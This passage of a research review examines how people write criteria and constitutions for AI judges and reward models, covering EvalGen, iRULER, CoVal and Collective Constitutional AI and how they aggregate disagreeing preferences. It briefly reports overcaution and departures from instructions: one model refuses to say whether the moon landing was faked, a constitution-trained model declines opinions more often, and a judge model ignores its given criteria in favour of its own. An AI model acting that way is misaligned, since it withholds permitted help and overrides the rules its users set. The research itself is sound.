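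In direct assessment, the most common change participants made was to write a more specific definition (37% of changes), followed by switching to another judge model (18%). One participant added that an inclusive invitation should use words such as "holiday" and "festive". Participants had interpreted "inclusive" differently. Some thought the invitation should name many cultures' holidays, others thought it should name none, and one wrote a criterion about keeping the price of gifts under a limit.

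Participants also changed their own verdicts. One said that the judge had been more accurate than they were and helped them find gaps in a quick assessment. That can be useful, but a person and a judge may come to agree because the person changed their verdict, so a tool that reports rising agreement should record which of them changed. Another participant complained that the model had its own opinions about how to evaluate and did not enforce the criteria. Rewording the criteria might not fix that.

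A more recent tool, *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026), gives people feedback on the rules themselves. It uses a rubric to help people improve a piece of writing. The rubric is a table with a row for each criterion and a column for each level of quality. The overall score is a weighted sum of the levels, with a maximum of 100. In the paper's example, the four weights are 25, 20, 30 and 25, and an advertisement reaches levels 3, 2, 3 and 3 out of 5, so its score is $(75 + 40 + 90 + 75)/5 = 56$. The writer can click on a level to learn why the draft did or did not reach it, and can ask for edits that would get it there. The writer can also see how much each improvement would add to the score. Raising the weakest criterion from level 2 to level 4, for example, would add 8 points.

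The tool helps people write their own rubrics in the same way, by scoring each rubric against a "rubric of rubrics" based on research into what makes criteria usable. In experiments with 48 people revising texts and 36 people creating rubrics, the tool raised quality scores more than a read-only rubric or plain-text feedback did. Participants also found it more helpful and felt more in control. An AI judge gave the quality scores, but they aligned well with the judgements of two human experts. A rubric can score well for clarity and structure and still describe the wrong preference, so a tool like this can improve a rubric's wording more reliably than the choice of what to reward.

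### Features that the evidence supports

There is reasonable evidence that two features help people write rules. The first is showing several answers side by side. In ConstitutionMaker's experiment, this gave people more to react to than a single acceptable answer did. The second is offering draft rules that people can edit. Eight of the nine developers who used EvalGen were pleasantly surprised by its suggested criteria, and one said the suggestions helped with writer's block. The evidence for both features is mostly about effort and satisfaction, and the participants had technical experience.

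People should keep control over which suggestions become rules. Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen, which lets a person choose the criteria, with a fully automatic system on AI-written product descriptions. Two of the researchers decided which descriptions were bad. EvalGen caught 73% of the bad descriptions with four checks, while the automatic system caught 49% with nine. Both sets of checks also rejected 39% of the good descriptions. On a second task, summarising medical conversations, EvalGen used three checks instead of five but caught no more bad answers.

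Participants who made comment filters mixed descriptions, word lists and examples, even when the system was built only for descriptions. This supports building a tool that accepts more than one kind of input. For people who cannot yet say what they dislike, Wang and colleagues suggest that a language model could propose a description based on a few labelled comments, though they have not tested this. It would probably suit a beginner better than writing a description from scratch, provided the beginner then tries the description on other comments.

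To help people repair rules, a tool should show each rule's verdicts separately. Four of the developers who used EvalGen asked to mark answers on each criterion, because the tool could not determine what was wrong from a single "bad" rating. Participants who used EvalAssist needed to see more of how the judge worked. One added an instruction to review each summary independently of the others, apparently unsure whether the judge already did so.

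People also need help finding bad answers that a judge has passed. EvalGen displayed a table with the result of every check on all 100 answers, including those that nobody had marked, and participants liked it more than almost anything else in the tool. Yet eight of the nine participants looked mainly at answers that had failed a check, to see whether the failure was fair. Only one went row by row looking for bad answers that had passed. A tool could correct for this habit by asking users to judge a random sample of passed answers before seeing the verdicts.

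## Whose rules are they when people disagree?

A comment filter only has to suit the person who wrote its rules, but a reward model or a constitution usually represents thousands of people, some of whom want opposite things. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a position paper on annotator disagreement, argues that differing preferences express people's values and are not errors. If so, more careful labelling would not remove the disagreement.

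### An average that describes nobody

Suppose 100 people rate two criteria for answers to political questions, from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). Everyone rates brevity at 4. Sixty people rate giving an opinion at 8 and 40 rate it at −7, so its average is (60 × 8 − 40 × 7)/100 = 2.

| | Gives an opinion | Is brief | Choice between a long answer with an opinion and a brief one without | Choice between a brief answer with an opinion and a long one without |
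|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group of 60 | 8 | 4 | With opinion (8 against 4) | With opinion (12 against 0) |
| Group of 40 | −7 | 4 | Without (4 against −7) | Without (0 against −3) |
| Average rules | 2 | 4 | Without (4 against 2) | With opinion (6 against 0) |

Both groups decide every pair by whether the answer gives an opinion, but the average rules always pick the brief answer. If the brief answer is the one that gives an opinion in half of the pairs, the average rules match half of each group's choices, which is no better than guessing. Following the larger group would match 60% of all choices but none of the smaller group's, so matching everyone would require a separate set of rules for each group.

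Combining labels also hides how much annotators disagreed. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* cites evidence that a model trained on combined labels earns the same reward for a decisive choice whether annotators largely agreed or were split.

### A thousand people's criteria

In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) collected real ratings of this kind at OpenAI. They recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries. All could read English and about a third lived in the US, according to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), an earlier report on the same participants. Each person saw up to 20 invented prompts on contested subjects and ranked four answers to each. A model had written the answers from different points of view. Participants then rated six criteria from −10 to 10 and could add and rate their own. Language models filtered out criteria that were unclear, irrelevant or self-contradictory,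 which left 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

The dataset comes in two versions. CoVal-full keeps all the remaining criteria, an average of 15.4 per prompt, including those that contradict each other. For CoVal-core, a language model with human reviewers rewrote every criterion as something an answer should do, merged duplicates, and kept up to four compatible criteria per prompt, choosing those with the highest average ratings. About 95% of prompts in CoVal-core have four criteria.

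In the full version, the score of an answer $x$ is

$$S(x)=\frac{1}{S_{\max}}\sum_{j} m_j(x)\,\bar r_j\,n_j^{1/4}$$

where $m_j(x)$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it does not, $\bar r_j$ is the criterion's average rating, $n_j$ is the number of people who rated it, and $S_{\max}$ is the highest achievable total. In the core version, the score is simply the share of criteria that the answer meets.

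The fourth root gives popular criteria only a small advantage. A criterion that 16 people rate at 6 on average adds 6 × 2 = 12 to the sum, while a criterion that only its author rated, at 10, adds 10. The average also hides disagreement. If eight people rate a criterion at 8 and eight rate it at −8, it adds nothing, the same as a criterion nobody cares about.

For the prompt "economic advantages of polygyny in rural senegal", the full version includes three criteria with positive averages that no answer can meet together. One limits the answer to economics, without moral or religious commentary unless the user asks for it. The other two require Islamic context and the drawbacks for women.

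The core version has rules for a neutral tone, cited economic advantages, simple analogies and a mention of gender equality, which conflicts with what the people who wanted only economics preferred. It has no rule about religion, so an answer with Islamic context can get the same score as one without it. The rubric therefore no longer shows the disagreement about religious context, which remains unresolved.

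Some conflicts remain after the pruning. In another prompt, a parent wants help talking to a child "about our beliefs on being gay" without saying what those beliefs are. The core criteria require the model to avoid personal opinions, and also to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. The second criterion takes a side, so it conflicts with the first, but two GPT-5 models got credit for meeting both.

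### Predicting a person and predicting a crowd

To test the scores, Hitzig and colleagues had 982 people, 685 of the original participants and 297 new people from 31 countries, rank answers to 140 of the prompts. Everyone ranked three versions of the answer that the crowd had originally liked best: the original, one that a model had rewritten to meet up to three more criteria, and one that the model had rewritten to be clearer and more helpful in general.

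When one person compared two answers, they preferred the one with the higher rubric score a little over 60% of the time. This was true for both versions of the rubric and for both old and new participants. The scores matched the crowd's average ordering more often, on 75% of pairs for CoVal-full and 76% for CoVal-core.

Disagreement between people could produce this gap, because it limits how well any score can predict individual choices. Suppose that in every pair, 70% of people prefer the same answer. A score that matched the majority's preference in 75% of pairs would then predict 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 60% of individual choices. Two people chosen at random would agree only 58% of the time ($0.7^2+0.3^2$), so agreement between raters is a fairer comparison than 100%. Hitzig and colleagues plot this agreement beside their results.

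The scores did worse on the original four answers, matching the crowd's ordering on only 61% of pairs for the full version and 58% for the core version, although the people who ranked those answers had also rated and written the criteria. Hitzig and colleagues caution that the two tests are hard to compare because the sets of answers differ. For instance, a model had rewritten one of the three answers in the later test to meet the criteria.

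Disagreement probably doesn't explain most of the shortfall on the original answers. OpenAI had a reasoning model rank those answers according to the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. Participants agreed with this one ranking about 80% of the time. The two studies may not have measured agreement in the same way, and the model had already been trained on data related to human preferences. Still, participants seem to have shared many preferences that either the written criteria or the scoring formula missed.

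The two versions of CoVal match the crowd equally well, but pruning may still have removed minority views. The crowd's ordering is an average, so a rubric can leave out those views without losing accuracy on this test. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that CoVal-core often reflects the dominant views among their participants. A better test of what pruning loses would measure accuracy separately for the people whose rankings differ most from the crowd's.

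The way the study collected criteria also puts minority views at a disadvantage. Participants rated only the criteria they wrote themselves and never saw anyone else's. If 200 people would have endorsed a criterion but only one of them thought to write it down, it has only one supporter in the data.

### Separate rules for people and groups

One way to avoid averaging people's preferences is to give each person or group its own rules. Findeis and colleagues tried this with Inverse Constitutional AI. They picked two Chatbot Arena users with different preferences and extracted three rules from each person's choices. They also extracted rules for two groups of PRISM annotators, A and B, who were born in different regions. An earlier analysis had found that Group A ranked the model Mistral-7B unusually high and Group B ranked Llama-2-7B unusually low, but had not explained why.

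| Choices by | Pairs | Agreement without rules | With their own rules | With the other's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 12 | 83.3% | 93.1% | 83.3% |
| User B | 9 | 88.9% | 94.4% | 79.6% |
| Group A | 30 | 58.3% | 77.2% | 50.0% |
| Group B | 80 | 57.1% | 61.5% | 37.9% |

In every row, the judge (GPT-4o) did best with the matching rules, but the results for individual users are based on very few choices. User A's rules raised the average number of correct predictions from 10 to about 11 out of 12, and User B's raised it from 8 to 8.5 out of 9.

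Findeis and colleagues had too few pairs to set any aside for testing, so some of the rules may fit only by luck. A rule that picks answers at random has about a 2% chance of matching at least eight of a person's nine choices, so about two in 100 such rules would fit this well. The researchers consider this acceptable for describing existing choices, but the results don't show whether a personal constitution would predict that person's next choice.

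The group constitutions may also reflect the models being compared rather than the annotators' preferences. For Group A, the researchers used only pairs in which Mistral-7B won, and for Group B only pairs in which Llama-2-7B lost. Group A's rules tended to favour concise answers, while Group B's often favoured more detail. If Mistral-7B usually writes shorter answers than its rivals, any set of pairs that it won would produce a rule about conciseness, whoever the annotators were. To separate the annotators' influence from the model's, the researchers could have extracted rules from pairs that Mistral-7B won with annotators born elsewhere. Differences between ARGO's rubrics for two populations may likewise come from the prompts, because each population saw different ones.

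Different rules can fit the same choices equally well, so such results may not describe a culture accurately. Findeis and colleagues warn that someone could pick the rules that support a prejudice. Differences between people also may not follow demographic lines. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) had ten people choose the better action in each of its scenarios. People chose actions that showed a given trait at consistent rates across all the demographic groups it recorded, although the paper recommends larger and more varied samples.

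Personal rules may also work worst for people with unusual preferences, who need them most. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that models predicting each annotator's opinions separately were more accurate for annotators who tended to agree with others. Having more labels from a person did not significantly improve predictions for that person. This evidence is correlational and concerns trained models, not written constitutions, but it means that a few more labels from someone with unusual preferences won't necessarily fix the problem. WIMHF's per-person weights are more cautious, because they start from a shared average and change only the weight on prose or lists.

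### Rules from a public vote

Even with separate rules, developers still need a shared default, because they often don't know who is asking. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, tried to write such a default with the public. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment.

The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, but excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with. Participants cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements, which moderators cut to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that a constitution could not fulfil. For example, they removed "The AI should report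 illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything.

A simple majority vote would have let a large group outvote a small one every time. The researchers instead used an algorithm to sort participants into groups with similar voting patterns, which produced two groups, and scored each statement $s$ by its *group-aware consensus*:

$$\text{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g} P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$$

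This multiplies together the share of each group that agrees. Suppose 95% of a group with 70 members support a statement, but only 40% of a group with 30 members do. Overall support is 78.5%, but the score is 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. The lowest score in the public constitution was 0.723, which two groups reach if about 85% of each support the statement. The researchers chose this threshold to give it 95 distinct ideas, as many as the constitution Anthropic already used, rather than for a democratic reason.

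Participants agreed on most statements, but the method filtered out the ones they disputed. One statement put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither made it into the constitution, so it has no rule on which should come first.

The researchers merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions for an AI judge. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The 75 resulting rules have no order of priority, and some conflict. One favours the response most likely to answer questions "without filter", while another rejects advice on unlawful acts. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

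Because Constitutional AI draws one rule at random for each comparison, a theme with several rules has more influence than a theme with one. At least four of the 75 rules favor truthful or accurate answers and only one favors the most creative answer, so truthfulness counts for more, even though nobody voted on its weight.

To measure the effect, the researchers trained two models the same way, except that one used the public constitution and the other used Anthropic's. The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas, but the public's put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. It also tended more than Anthropic's to describe what the AI should do instead of what it should avoid.

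The two models scored about the same on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and people who talked to both found little difference in helpfulness or harmlessness. The public model relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of BBQ, a test that asks questions with too little information to answer. It also answered some questions that the other model avoided. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, for example, it explained the scientific consensus, while the other model refused to answer.

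Although the public model follows the public's rules for an AI, its answers to political opinion surveys were slightly less like Americans' answers than the other model's were. The gap was 2 to 3 percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues attribute it to the public model declining more often to give an opinion, probably because its rules stress impartiality.

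The experiment shows that changing the constitution changes the model, but the researchers did not directly measure whether the model obeys each rule. Participants also voted on general statements without seeing how a model would apply them. They might have voted differently after reading two answers based on different interpretations of "impartial".

### Settling a disagreement or only seeing it

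Readable rules may well help people reach agreement. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate a constitution far more easily than the opaque choices of crowdworkers. Some disputes are also about wording. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), two people disagreed when applying the same criterion about decoration on a saree. Community members had said in workshops that a decorated golden border was fine but that extra decoration on the rest of the cloth was not. The rubric's designer knew this, but the other annotator had only the text, so clearer wording could have resolved the disagreement.

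People can also use written rules to check whether a dispute makes a practical difference. Under one CoVal criterion, a model should encourage a parent to express unconditional love for a child regardless of the child's sexual orientation. Hitzig and colleagues point out that anyone who thinks the criterion inappropriate can lower its weight or remove it and see whether the models' ranking changes. If the ranking stays the same, people can choose a model without agreeing on the criterion. They could not run this check with only a label or a reward score.

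However, people can agree on a rule's wording and still disagree about what it requires. The same study of cultural images found that annotators often disagreed about whether a guide cane's pattern was "too decorative". Better wording might reduce this disagreement but would not end it, because the annotators had different ideas of how much decoration is too much. Huang and colleagues likewise note that people may share a general principle and disagree about how to apply it. High agreement on "be fair and impartial" may therefore be weak evidence that people would accept the same answer on abortion.

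After a disagreement is identified, someone still has to choose between the two sides. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the collective constitution as a kind of majority rule. Group-aware consensus limits the majority's power by giving each large bloc something close to a veto, but blocking a rule doesn't produce a compromise. Without an agreed rule, the judge decides the disputed cases using whatever preferences it already has.

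OpenAI used people's views to revise its Model Spec but left those people out of the decisions. Participants' rankings differed from the Model Spec mainly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and a reasoning model turned these differences into proposed changes, and internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. Nobody asked the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. The reviewers had reasons to overrule them, since people who judge one answer at a time may not consider how a permissive rule could help someone manipulate voters on a large scale. OpenAI also concedes that on some questions no single default will satisfy everyone.

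On this evidence, written rules can settle disagreements that come from unclear wording or that do not affect the decision at hand. When values conflict, they mostly make it easier to see whose views lost. This is still useful if developers publish the votes and the rejected rules along with the final list. Huang and colleagues did so, which lets anyone check which statements narrowly missed the 0.723 threshold and how a lower threshold would have changed the constitution.
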